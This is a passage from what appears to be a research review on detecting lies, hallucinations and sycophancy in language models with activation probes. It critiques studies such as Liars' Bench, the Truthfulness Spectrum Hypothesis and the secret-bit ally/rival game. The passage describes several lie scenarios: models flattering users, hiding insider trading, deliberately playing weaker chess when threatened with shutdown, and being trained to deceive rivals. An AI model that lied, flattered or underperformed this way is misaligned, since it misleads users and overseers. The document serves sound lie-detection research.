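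The study used ten models from four families: Llama 3.1 and 3.2, Google's Gemma 3, and the open models OLMo and OLMo 2. The data came from Azaria and Mitchell's statements, MMLU, TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA, a set of science questions that need some reasoning. For the question sets, the researchers joined each question to one candidate answer.

The study compared three methods. Two were probes on the last token's activation, one linear and one a small network like Azaria and Mitchell's. The third, P(True), uses no activations. Its prompt contains six solved examples and a question about whether a new statement is correct, and its score is the probability the model gives to "correct" relative to "incorrect".

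To put all the rewordings on one scale, Haller and colleagues measured how unfamiliar each version was to the model. They used perplexity,

exp( −(1/N) Σ log pᵢ )

where N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to token i after the ones before it. If a model gives every token a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4. In a ten-token sentence, a typo that lowers one of those probabilities to 1/1,000 raises the perplexity to about 7.

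Perplexity is only an indirect measure of unfamiliarity, so Haller and colleagues checked it against OLMo's public training data. Versions of the statements whose six-token sequences were more common in that data tended to have lower perplexity (correlation −0.69).

The table shows what each rewording did to the small network's results on Azaria and Mitchell's statements in Llama 3.1 8B.

| Rewording | Change to the text | Perplexity | AUROC |
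|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | One to five random character edits | Rises | Falls in proportion |
| Stray punctuation | A symbol every 25 characters, then every 20, down to every 5 | Rises | Falls in proportion |
| "Yoda" word order | "Much to learn, you still have." | Rises | Falls in proportion |
| Negation | The sentence is negated and its label flips | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Translation | French or Spanish, by machine | No measurable rise | Falls further |

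Negation didn't hurt either kind of activation probe, so Haller and colleagues attribute Levinstein and Herrmann's failures to the trained probe rather than the model's representation. This fits Bürger and colleagues' analysis, because a probe retrained on negated statements can use the direction t_G − t_P, which separates true negated statements from false ones even when t_P is longer than t_G. The probes' success on negated statements therefore doesn't show that affirmative and negated statements share a direction.

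The results on translated statements are harder to explain. Bürger and colleagues' classifier lost only a few points on German versions of its statements, without any retraining. Haller and colleagues used other languages and a machine-translation model, and translation errors could account for some of the loss they found.

### How fast true and false stop separating

For each model and dataset, Haller and colleagues fitted a line to AUROC against average perplexity. A steeper negative slope means the probe gets worse faster as the text becomes less familiar. On the original text, the small network's AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 0.75 to 0.98 across the four datasets. Some of its slopes in other models differ widely.

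| Model | Azaria and Mitchell | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 | −0.10 | −0.05 | +0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.77 | −1.76 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −2.22 | −1.77 | −5.30 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.62 | −0.63 | −0.50 | −1.20 |

Haller and colleagues call these slopes standardized, but a slope standardized on both axes always lies between −1 and 1, so the sizes are useful only for rough comparison. A slope near zero doesn't necessarily show that a probe is robust, because the performance of a probe that starts near chance can't fall much. They left Llama 3.2 1B out of their comparison of model sizes for this reason. Gemma's linear probes had slopes of 0.00 with a standard error of 0.00 in seven of eight cases, which is what we would expect if their scores were constant.

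The slope also depends on text length. In a hundred-token passage, the earlier typo would raise the perplexity only from 4 to about 4.2. If it did the same damage to the probe as in the short sentence, the slope would be about 13 times as steep. In Haller and colleagues' MMLU results, the five topics with the longest texts, including three history courses and professional medicine, also have the five steepest slopes. Their conclusion that history is learned less robustly than sociology may be partly due to the length of the history passages.

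They also repeated the MMLU analysis on only the questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly. The AUROC was higher, but the slopes were at least as steep (−0.67 compared with −0.53 for the small network), so gaps in the model's knowledge of the original questions can't explain the decline.

### A fault in the probe or in the representation

Haller and colleagues conclude that the model's internal representation of truth is itself brittle. Retraining the probe rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that the representation was good and the old probe missed it, but leaves three others open.

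Some rewordings may change whether a statement is true. Random character edits can make "Tantalum has the symbol Ta" false while it is still labeled true. Other rewordings may move the information the probe needs. In "Yoda" word order, the word that determines whether the statement is true often comes early, but the probe still uses the last token. Haller and colleagues also chose each probe's layer using the original text, so a signal that moved to another layer would count as lost.

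The layer problem could be worst in the largest model. The layers tried were 16, 20, 24 and 28, plus the eighth from the end and the last. In Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, this leaves out everything between 35% and about 90% of the way through.

The 70B model's own judgements support this suspicion. On Azaria and Mitchell's statements, P(True) had a slope of −0.37, much flatter than the small network's −1.53 on the same text. If the rewordings had destroyed the model's knowledge, its answers should have suffered as much as the probe. In the 8B model, however, P(True) had the steeper slope, at −0.64 compared with −0.43. P(True) also declined in most models, so the rewordings probably make some statements harder for the models to judge.

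For someone who wants to use a probe, the size of the drop in performance matters more than its cause. Even a probe retrained on messy text got worse, and one trained only on clean sentences would probably do no better.

### Twenty-two detectors and a text-only control

The same worry applies to benchmarks for question answering and longer text. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 methods of detecting hallucinations, meaning answers that are false or unsupported by the source material. The methods included activation probes, measures of agreement among sampled answers, and scores based on output probabilities. All 22 were run on Llama-3.3-70B with six datasets, and a few were run on eleven other models.

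They argue that four of the datasets reveal the label. In HaluEval, MedHallu, TruthfulQA and a legal set, both the correct and the hallucinated answer appear in the prompt. In HaluBench and RAGTruth, a model wrote the answers freely, and someone labelled them afterwards. RAGTruth's answers draw on retrieved passages, and human experts checked them.

As a control, Hussain and Kantarcioglu computed the similarity between the hallucinated and the reference answer from their words alone, giving rare words more weight. They flagged detectors whose AUROC was within 0.05 of this control's on the same dataset. The control is not a trained classifier, and its design is unclear because the formula gives one number for each pair of answers, which cannot by itself rank one answer above the other.

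The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's probe, DRIFT, is a logistic regression on the differences between average activations at four upper layers. Their version of Azaria and Mitchell's classifier is also a logistic regression, on the last token's activations at one layer. The mass-mean direction needs paired answers, and SelfCheckGPT compares ten sampled answers for contradictions.

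| Method | HaluEval | MedHallu | Legal | TruthfulQA | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text similarity only | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.77 | |
| Mass-mean direction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.87 | | |
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| Azaria and Mitchell's classifier | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
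| P(True) | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

HaluEval is the clearest case of a misleading benchmark. A text-similarity control reaches an AUROC of 0.98 on it, so DRIFT's 0.96 is no evidence about the activations. When Hussain and Kantarcioglu had the model answer the HaluEval questions freely, DRIFT's AUROC fell to 0.62. On MedHallu, the mass-mean direction scores 1.00 and easily beats the control, but they discount this result too, because GPT-4 wrote the answer pairs while seeing the reference. A text control can therefore miss a flaw that is obvious from how the data was made.

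### Which detectors survive

Hussain and Kantarcioglu report that only DRIFT and Azaria and Mitchell's classifier hold up consistently. Both use labelled examples and upper-layer activations. A simpler version of DRIFT that joins the layers' activations without taking differences between them did equally well, so the differences seem to add little.

The evidence from HaluBench is fairly strong. The two remaining methods both averaged 0.879 across the twelve models, compared with 0.557 for SelfCheckGPT. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier beat the text control by more than 0.05 on eleven of the twelve models. On Llama-3.3-70B, it closed about 61% of the gap between the control's score of 0.77 and a perfect score.

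The case is much weaker on TruthfulQA, where the classifier averaged 0.706 and DRIFT 0.669. The text control, which uses no model, scores 0.69 there. Under Hussain and Kantarcioglu's 0.05 rule, Azaria and Mitchell's classifier passes in only two of the twelve models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. DRIFT doesn't pass in Llama-3.3-70B, where its margin is 0.04.

Neither probe works on RAGTruth, even when trained on it. The task is to detect claims that the passages don't support, which aren't necessarily false, and there were only about 400 training examples. Hussain and Kantarcioglu regard RAGTruth as an unsolved benchmark for every method. They write that all methods score between 0.43 and 0.57, but their results table lists 0.78 for a probe that uses how much activations vary across ten sampled answers.

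Other figures also conflict. DRIFT's in-domain AUROC on HaluEval is 0.96 in one table, 0.91 in another and 0.64 in a third, and a diagram shows the text control on HaluBench at about 0.50 instead of 0.77. Results are strong in every table that covers HaluBench and weak in every table that covers RAGTruth, so these patterns are more reliable than any single number.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu also tested DRIFT across datasets in Llama-3.3-70B, without refitting. When trained on HaluEval, it scored 0.725 on HaluBench, not far below the 0.804 of a probe trained on HaluBench itself. When trained on MedHallu, the legal set or RAGTruth, it scored between 0.307 and 0.346 on HaluBench, which means it ranked the answers backwards. They conclude that probes transfer between datasets built the same way, but not between datasets that put the answers in the prompt and datasets that don't. Yet their best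 transfer was from HaluEval, which puts the answers in the prompt, to HaluBench, which does not.

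## Five kinds of truth, and answers that flatter the user

Hussain and Kantarcioglu found good transfer and reversed transfer in the same table. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* offers an explanation for such mixed results. It proposes that the activations contain truth directions of every degree of generality. Some separate true from false in every domain, some in several domains, and some in only one, and a probe fitted to a single dataset usually finds a mixture of them. The paper also argues that both sides of the dispute have drawn conclusions that transfer scores can't support. A failed transfer may mean only that the probe missed a general direction, as in the introduction's toy example, and a successful one doesn't rule out narrower directions.

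### The statements and the lies

To test this, the researchers built sets of true and false statements of five kinds.

| Kind | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides. | A triangle has four sides. |
| Empirical | Paris is the capital of France. | Berlin is the capital of France. |
| Logical | "If P then Q" has the contrapositive "If not Q, then not P". | "If P then Q" has the contrapositive "If Q then P". |
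| Fictional | Captain America's real name is Steve Rogers. | Captain America's real name is Tony Stark. |
| Ethical | Telling a jury the correct information: "This is not wrong." | Telling a jury the correct information: "This is wrong." |

Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the first four kinds, about 1,200 statements each, half of them true. It wrote the true claims first, then made false versions by adding "not", changing a quantity or substituting wrong information. The researchers removed ambiguous statements by hand. The ethical set has 4,000 examples, adapted from an existing collection of moral judgements. The probed model processes each factual claim as if it were its own reply to "Please tell me a fact", and the probe uses the average activation over the reply's tokens.

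Writing the true claims first may have left a cue in the data, because "not" will appear more often in false statements than in true ones. Suppose that a third of the false claims contain "not" and none of the true ones do. A classifier that looked only for that word would then have an AUROC of

1/3 + (1/2)(2/3) ≈ 0.67

This is far below the scores the probes reached. But the cue points the same way in all four sets, so it would help a probe transfer between them. The researchers acknowledge that machine-written statements may contain spurious cues, but they do not report the score that wording alone would give.

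Two more sets are about lying. One covers sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The researchers asked the model multiple-choice questions from 25 mostly scientific MMLU subjects and treated its answers as its beliefs. They then asked again, this time adding an opening where an invented expert, such as a Stanford physics professor, gives a preferred answer. If the model switched to the expert's answer, they counted the new answer as a lie. Llama-3.3-70B switched on 8.5% of the questions.

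They paired each lie with an honest case that has the same question and biography, but in which the expert prefers the model's original answer. Because the question is the same and the model agrees with the user in both cases, a probe can't succeed by detecting hard questions or agreement. The label records whether the model contradicted its earlier answer, which can differ from whether the answer is wrong, since a model may switch from a wrong answer to the right one. The results were similar when they kept only questions that the model had first answered correctly, so that every switch led to a wrong answer.

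The other set reuses Azaria and Mitchell's statements but puts an instruction before them: "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world." The user now expects falsehoods, so the researchers label the false statements honest and the true ones lies. On this expectation-inverted set, a probe that tracked only statement truth would have an AUROC near 0, while one that tracked whether the reply misleads the user would have an AUROC near 1.

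### Where transfer worked and where it broke down

Most of the experiments use Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with logistic-regression probes at layer 33 of 80. The researchers chose the layer, the type of probe and the tokens that gave the best average transfer among the five kinds of statement, so the transfer scores may be slightly too favourable. The table gives some of the results.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
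|---|---|---|
| Any one set | The same set | Above 0.95 |
| Definitional | Empirical | 0.99 |
| Definitional, empirical, logical and fictional | Sycophancy | 0.62 |
| Sycophancy | Definitional | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted | The five kinds | About 0.28 |
| All sets pooled | Each set | About as high as the best single probe |

Probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth worked well on the others. They also transferred to some, but not all, of three existing datasets in which the model deceives someone in its own words. They scored near chance, at around 0.55 to 0.6, on sycophancy and the expectation-inverted dataset, as did probes built to the designs of earlier studies. Results were similar for Llama-3.1-8B.

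A probe trained on the sycophancy set scores above 0.95 there, so the near-chance scores on sycophancy do not mean that the activations lack the information. It is less clear what that probe detects, but it might respond to a conflict between the expert's answer and the one the model would have given. A plain statement about triangles involves no such conflict.

The AUROC of 0.28 has a simpler explanation. Training on the expectation-inverted set teaches the probe to give true statements low scores, so if it learned anything about statement truth, it should rank ordinary statements backwards. Reversing its sign would give an AUROC of 0.72, which suggests that it relied partly on a truth signal and partly on something specific to the role-play. Probes trained on ordinary statements scored near 0.5 on the inverted set. They should have scored near 0 if the instruction to be dishonest had left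 the truth signal in place and only reversed the labels, so the instruction seems to disturb the signal itself.

Because of these opposite labels, the joint probe, trained on every domain, must score "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" high as a reply to a request for a fact and low as a remark by someone pretending to be dishonest. A direction for statement truth alone can't do that. The labels share something closer to honesty towards the user, which depends on the prompt as well as the sentence. There is a separate dispute over whether the success of joint training proves that the domains share a direction.

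### A similarity measure that follows transfer

Comparing the angles between the probes' directions did not explain these results well. The ordinary cosine was near zero for most pairs of domains, including pairs that transferred almost perfectly. The researchers replaced it with the Mahalanobis cosine similarity,

cos_Σ(θ_A, θ_B) = θ_AᵀΣθ_B / ( √(θ_AᵀΣθ_A) · √(θ_BᵀΣθ_B) )

where θ_A is the direction of the transferred probe, θ_B is the direction of a probe trained on the test domain, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. If Σ were the identity matrix, this would be the ordinary cosine.

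The Mahalanobis cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Probe A gives each activation h the score θ_A · h. Over the test data, the variance of these scores is θ_AᵀΣθ_A, and their covariance with probe B's scores is θ_AᵀΣθ_B. The correlation is this covariance divided by the standard deviations of the two sets of scores, which is the formula for the Mahalanobis cosine.

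The toy data from the introduction, with its truth and cue coordinates, shows how this differs from an angle. One probe could use only truth, (1, 0), and another only the cue, (0, 1).

| Test data | Ordinary cosine | Mahalanobis cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Original: cue rises with truth | 0 | 1 |
| Reversed: cue falls as truth rises | 0 | −1 |
| Cue unrelated to truth | 0 | 0 |

The angle between the probes is the same in every row, but the Mahalanobis cosine differs depending on whether the probes' scores on the data agree, disagree or are unrelated.

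Real activations add another problem for the ordinary cosine. In the 70B model an activation has 8,192 numbers, but the researchers estimate that their data effectively varies in fewer than 100 dimensions. The parts of θ that lie in the other dimensions hardly affect any score, yet they count fully towards the angle. Suppose that two probes share exactly the same useful part, of length 1, and that each also has a random part of length 3 in dimensions where the data doesn't vary. If the random parts are at right angles, the ordinary cosine is

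1 / (1² + 3²) = 0.1

although both probes give every example the same score. A low cosine like those behind Azizian and colleagues' claim of near-orthogonality can therefore hide close agreement.

Across pairs of training and test sets, a linear fit on the Mahalanobis cosine explained 98% of the variation in AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

### Why the fit is so close

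Three of the same researchers later worked out the reason. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, assume that the test data has equal numbers of true and false examples and that a probe's scores form a bell curve within each class. Let s be the gap between the average true score and the average false score, divided by the standard deviation within a class. Then the AUROC of the transferred probe is

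Φ(s / √2)

This is the same formula as the earlier one for log probability. If the reference probe, the one trained on the test domain, separates the classes by a wide margin, the Mahalanobis cosine is approximately

s / √(4 + s²)

This is also the correlation between the transferred probe's scores and the true-or-false labels. When a reference probe separates the classes that well, its scores take almost only two values, one for true and one for false, so correlating with it is nearly the same as correlating with the labels.

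Both formulas rise with s and then level off, so similarly that plotting one against the other gives almost a straight line. Its slope at the centre is 1/√π, or about 0.564.

| s | Mahalanobis cosine | AUROC | 0.5 + 0.564 × cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

By the same formulas, the AUROC of 0.28 from the expectation-inverted set corresponds to a Mahalanobis cosine of about −0.38.

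So the measure explains transfer but does not forecast it. Computing it requires a reference probe, which needs labelled examples from the test domain, and a researcher who has those labels could compute the transferred probe's AUROC directly. Ying and colleagues list this as a limitation. They suggest that a reference probe fitted without labels, by a method such as CCS, might make forecasts possible, but they have not tested it.

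The relationship held for three models, several layers and 24 datasets, which covered truth as well as classifying text by gender and standard tasks such as sentiment and topic classification. With a logistic regression reference probe, R² was always above 0.93, while R² for the ordinary cosine fell as low as 0.06. With a mass-mean reference probe, R² fell to 0.79, so the measure suits logistic regression better than the mass-mean probes that many truth studies use. Ying and colleagues' simulations show that the fit gets worse when one class is much rarer than the other, as errors often are in practice.

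### Removing directions to see what remains

A joint probe can show that some direction works on every domain, but it can't show that narrower directions exist too. To find those, the researchers removed general directions from the activations and looked for what was left. They used a method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). After fitting a probe with direction θ, they subtracted from every activation its component along θ:

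h′ = h − (θ · h / |θ|²) θ

The probe now gives every activation the same score. A new probe fitted to the altered activations has to use a direction at right angles to the old one. The researchers repeated these steps to get a series of directions.

The researchers first trained probes on all the domains pooled. The accuracy of the first direction ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on a set about hiding insider trading, and the next few directions also did well in every domain. The researchers then removed directions that only some of the domains share, such as those common to definitional, empirical and fictional statements. Finally, they fitted probes to each domain separately. Most of these directions were accurate in their own domain and near chance in the others.

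The experiment shows that one model contains both shared and domain-specific directions, but how narrow the last directions are depends on how much the researchers removed beforehand. The main text describes 14 shared directions, while the appendix gives 21 in one place and a list that adds up to 22 in another. It is also uncertain whether the domain-specific directions represent truth. A pattern that appears in the false definitions Gemini writes, but not in its false claims about fictional characters, would produce a direction with the same properties.

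The researchers used a different method, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), to look for directions of intermediate generality. LEACE changes the activations as little as possible while preventing any linear probe from using them to predict a chosen label. They erased the truth label for one of the five kinds of truth, retrained the probes on the altered activations and tested them on every domain.

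Accuracy fell to chance for probes of the erased kind, as intended, while probes for the other kinds remained almost perfect in-domain. A domain therefore has usable truth directions beyond those it shares with the erased one. But the retrained probes transferred less widely than before, working on some domains and failing completely on others. Which ones failed depended on both the erased kind and the training set. Some of the remaining directions must therefore work on several domains but not all.

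The researchers summarized this pattern by fitting a model in which each group of domains can share some directions of its own. In this model, a probe transfers from domain A to domain B to the extent that it relies on directions from groups containing both, and erasing a third domain removes the directions of every group that includes it. The fit gave the most weight to groups of three to six domains, including one made up of ethical, definitional and logical statements.

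They present this as mathematical validation, which overstates it. Eight domains can form 255 groups, and a penalty in the fit favours solutions that use few of them. The result is one simple description of the transfer scores, and others might fit about as well. The selective failures are stronger evidence for intermediate directions, since they don't depend on this model.

### Before and after chat training

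The researchers also asked why sycophancy differs from the other kinds of truth. They compared chat models with the base models they were built from.

| Probe trained on four kinds of statement, tested on sycophancy | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Llama 8B | 0.74 | 0.59 |

The probes' directions were also more similar in the base models. The researchers conclude that chat training moves the representation of sycophantic lies away from that of other falsehoods, and suggest this may help explain why chat models flatter users more. In two Qwen models, the difference appeared only when the researchers fitted the probes with a much stronger penalty on large θ, so it depends somewhat on the fitting method. Even in the base models, 0.74 is too low for a reliable detector.

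The link to behaviour is the weakest part of the argument, because the comparison doesn't show that the change in geometry causes flattery. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) reports evidence against that link. Pandey trained Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B to resist agreeing with users' mistakes. Sycophancy fell by 93% in Mistral-7B and 46% in Gemma-2-2B, but the transfer of probes between sycophancy and factual falsehoods changed by less than 0.05 in AUROC. In these models, at least, training could change how often a model flatters users with little change in how well its probes transfer.

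Pandey's other results complicate the idea that sycophancy has a separate representation. In twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, Pandey ranked the attention heads by how much their outputs differ between true and false statements, then ranked them again using prompts in which the user states a right or a wrong belief. Typically about two-thirds of the top heads appeared in both rankings. Switching off the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its rate of sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy in judging facts barely changed, from 69% to 70%.

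These findings are compatible with poor transfer, because the same heads can write different directions for different tasks. Agreement with a user's opinions, where there is no right answer, involves many of the same heads but a direction almost at right angles to the one for factual errors. The two studies also probe at different points. Pandey uses the last token of the prompt, before the model replies, while *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* averages over the reply, in which the model has given in or kept its answer.

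### Steering with general and specific directions

The researchers behind the spectrum hypothesis also tested whether their directions affect what a model writes. They used Llama-3.1-8B and 1,024 factual questions from SimpleQA, pairing each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. They then added a direction to the model's activations at layer 15 and measured the change in

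log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

The domain-specific directions produced an average change of +0.05, which makes the correct answer about 5% more probable relative to the wrong one. The domain-general direction produced a change of −0.07, which makes the correct answer about 7% less probable by the same measure. Both effects were largest (about +0.10 and −0.11) on questions where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer, and minimal where it favoured the wrong one. The directions that helped mostly made the wrong answer less probable, whereas the general direction made both answers more probable, especially the wrong one.

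This may be because the general direction is a sum of domain-specific ones, and only the domain-specific ones affect the model's output. A general probe could then detect falsehoods in many domains without being good at preventing them. But the test was narrow. SimpleQA consists of factual questions, which favours directions fitted to factual statements, and the sycophancy direction did even more harm than the general one. The researchers report no comparison with random directions of the same size, which would help to show whether changes as small as 0.05 are meaningful.

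They acknowledge that these effects adjust the model's confidence but do not reliably change its answers. Their datasets don't cover every kind of truth, and they looked only for linear structure. Their study of chat training focused on sycophancy, though the training may have changed other representations too. For lie detection, they recommend training probes on the most varied data available, but warn that a broadly trained probe could still miss a new kind of deception.

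## From statements to lies told in conversation

In 2025, Kretschmar and colleagues released Liars' Bench, which covers several kinds of lies besides the flattery and expectation-inverted lies on which the probes in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* scored near chance. It contains 72,863 honest and lying replies written by four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A reply counts as a lie if the model asserts something it believes to be false. The benchmark treats whatever a model consistently asserts when it has no reason to lie as its belief. An honest mistake is therefore not a lie, so this label differs from both statement truth and answer correctness.

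### One probe, five kinds of lie

The benchmark's main detector, the Mean Probe, is trained only on instructed lies. Its training data contains each statement twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to deceive. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) list its scores for Llama-3.3-70B at layer 20 of 80 in *The Geometry of Lies*, and they trained a probe the same way at layer 40. Most descriptions in the table follow *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), an auditing study that uses the same data.

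| Dataset | How the model lies | Lies among replies | AUROC, layer 20 | AUROC, layer 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | Claims the opposite of its established description of itself | 167 of 267 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Instructed deception | Answers wrongly, after an instruction to deceive, on a statement it otherwise gets right | 3,045 of 5,432 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Insider trading | Hides its insider trading | 423 of 1,080 | 0.93 | 0.34 |
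| Harm-pressure choice | Picks a different answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions | 134 of 2,134 | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | Denies knowing the answer when the user states a harmful purpose | 139 of 2,139 | 0.12 | 0.94 |

The other two datasets come from models fine-tuned to lie. One of these models denies knowing the user's gender, and the Mean Probe scores 0.45 on its replies.

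The results depend heavily on the layer. The deeper probe ranks denials of knowledge well, but it ranks the replies about insider trading backwards, and the average over the five datasets rises only from 0.68 to 0.78. A probe that ranks answers well can still fail to detect lies. The benchmark sets its threshold so that a probe flags 1% of answers to ordinary requests. At that threshold, the layer-40 probe flags none of the 139 false denials, despite its AUROC of 0.94.

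That 0.94 is also less impressive than it looks. Of the 139 lies, 125 say that the model doesn't know the answer, and so do 135 of the 2,000 honest replies. A rule that flags every such denial, without any activations, has an AUROC of

(1 + 125/139 − 135/2,000) / 2 ≈ 0.916

To remove this cue, Al Zami and colleagues kept only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." These include 78 lies and 112 honest replies, and the layer-40 probe scores 0.78 on them. Most random directions score below 0.73 on the same replies, so a little signal remains. However, the lies and honest denials answer different questions, and the probe may be responding to the questions.

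The benchmark's other detectors had trouble with this dataset too. The strongest detector overall, a language model that judged the transcripts, couldn't detect these lies because the transcripts don't show what the tested model knows. A Follow-Up Probe also failed. It uses the activation at a "No" that researchers insert after the question "Was your last response deceptive?" Only a probe trained on the benchmark itself succeeded.

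Al Zami and colleagues then trained a probe on each of the five datasets, and on the instruction pairs, and tested it on the others. The average AUROC was 0.983 on the dataset used for training and 0.732 on the others, with six of the 30 transfers below 0.5. When they trained on all but one dataset and tested on the one left out, the average rose to 0.850. Pooling training data similarly helped Liu and colleagues' probes.

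They also tried a direction that needs no labelled lies, computed by subtracting the model's average activation when it plays honest characters from its average when it plays deceptive ones. This direction transferred better than the single-dataset probes in Llama (0.916), Mistral and Gemma, but worse in Qwen2.5-72B (0.453 against 0.559). In Llama, it did no better than the best random directions when the replies had identical wording. This means much of its success came from how a denial is phrased.

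### Lies in the model's own words

These failures may occur because the training text is artificial. In instruction pairs, the model's reply contains a researcher's sentence that the model might never have written itself. Researchers call such text off-policy and the model's own text on-policy. A probe trained on off-policy lies may learn features that are missing from lies the model writes itself.

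In the Anthropic study *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation by collecting about 200,000 labelled replies from open-weight models. They asked each question neutrally to record what the model believed, applied pressure, and checked whether the answer changed. In one of their 12 settings, a model playing chess is told that its makers will shut it down if its rating rises too high, and it then chooses a weaker move. In another, the model picks a wrong option because a star marks it, then explains its choice without mentioning the star. GPT-5, given the correct answers, reviewed the labels and changed about a quarter of them.

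The detectors were fine-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 3, not linear probes, and were trained to answer whether a reply in a transcript was a lie. Each training run used about 5,000 examples covering half the kinds of lie, and the detectors were tested on the other half.

| Lies tested | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Kinds included in training, before fine-tuning | 0.60 |
| Kinds included in training, after fine-tuning | 0.95 |
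| Kinds left out of training | 0.70–0.75 |

On new kinds of lie, the fine-tuned detectors barely beat the same models prompted to judge the transcripts, so off-policy training text can't be the only cause of poor transfer. Adding more varied lies to the training data didn't help, and most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples.

Hopkins and colleagues concluded that surface similarity predicted transfer better than their categories of lie did. Training on cases where a model denies that it can produce ASCII art helped to detect deliberate underperformance at chess, and both involve claims of inability. Training on one form of flattery helped with other forms, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play.

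The labels are uncertain. For one type of flattery, GPT-5 disagreed with the original label 46% of the time, and a model that changes its answer under pressure may be confused or playing a role rather than lying. Random labelling errors would also have lowered the in-domain score, so they can't explain the drop from 0.95. Systematic errors could explain it, because a detector can learn them in one setting and then do worse in another where they are absent.

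On-policy training seems to help linear probes somewhat. When Al Zami and colleagues replaced the instruction pairs with 3,285 replies written by Llama, about half of them lies, the layer-40 probe's average over the five datasets rose from 0.778 to 0.878. The new training set was also about six times as large, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who wrote the text.

### When the true answer is also the expected one

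A training set can leave a more basic ambiguity, which *The Truth Was Never Gone* demonstrates with a small game. The system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user, who is either an ally or a rival, asks for it. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. It replies with a letter, and the code that maps bits to letters changes on every trial, so a probe can't succeed by predicting a particular letter. The probe is a logistic regression that predicts the true bit from the activation at the last token of the prompt.

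Suppose that the training data contains only allies. On every example, the true bit and the expected answer are the same, so a probe trained to predict one gets exactly the same labels as a probe trained to predict the other. High accuracy on new ally trials can't settle which of the two the probe has learned. On rival trials the labels are opposites, and so for any probe

AUROC for the truth = 1 − AUROC for the expected answer

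The expected answer corresponds to the cue in the introduction's toy data. When the training data include both allies and rivals, the two labels disagree on half the examples, so a probe can no longer fit the data by following the expected answer.

In the main experiment, Gemma-2-9B learned through reinforcement learning to give rivals the wrong answer every time. At the last layer, the probe trained on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials, while a probe trained on both kinds of trial had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations. The true bit could still be read from the activations, and the low score came from the choice of training data.

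In four of the reward-trained models, the probe trained on both had a cosine between 0.53 and 0.59 with the ally probe, so it is not simply the ally probe with its sign reversed, which would have a cosine of −1. The mixed training set had about twice as many examples (700 compared with about 350), and the experiment didn't test how much that contributed.

The ambiguity doesn't always lead to failure. In models that gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, the ally probes scored 0.815 and 0.969. Even for one model, two probes can do equally well on ally trials but differ widely on lies. In another experiment, Llama-3.1-8B received 15 differently worded instructions to mislead rivals. A probe trained on ally trials under one wording, then used without refitting, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on rival trials under the other 14. Probes refitted to the ally trials of each wording scored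 between 0.080 and 1.000. Under one wording, the fixed and refitted probes were both perfect on held-out ally trials, but on rival trials the fixed probe scored 0.986 and the refitted probe scored 0.080.

Because the prompt states the bit, the probe may only be detecting a copy of the input. In a harder version, the model must work out the bit by comparing two quantities. When Gemma-2-9B was instructed to deceive, the probe trained on allies and rivals stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, so the activations contained a result that the model had computed. Training on both still requires labelled examples of the model deceiving someone, which a person looking for unknown lies may not have.

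### Eight probes and fifteen personas

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* shows the same ambiguity in published probes. In the study, three models gave 8,916 replies to factual questions while playing 15 characters with false beliefs, including an astrologer, a medieval physician and a party member from Orwell's *1984*. The study defined a lie as a reply that contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, so a probe that tracks the character's beliefs fails by definition.

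The comparison covers eight earlier linear probes, which differ mainly in their training data. One of them, trained on statements about cities and Spanish words, was also adapted to a chat format. In the "separate prompts" column, only the false answer follows the character's instructions, and in the "same prompt" column, both do.

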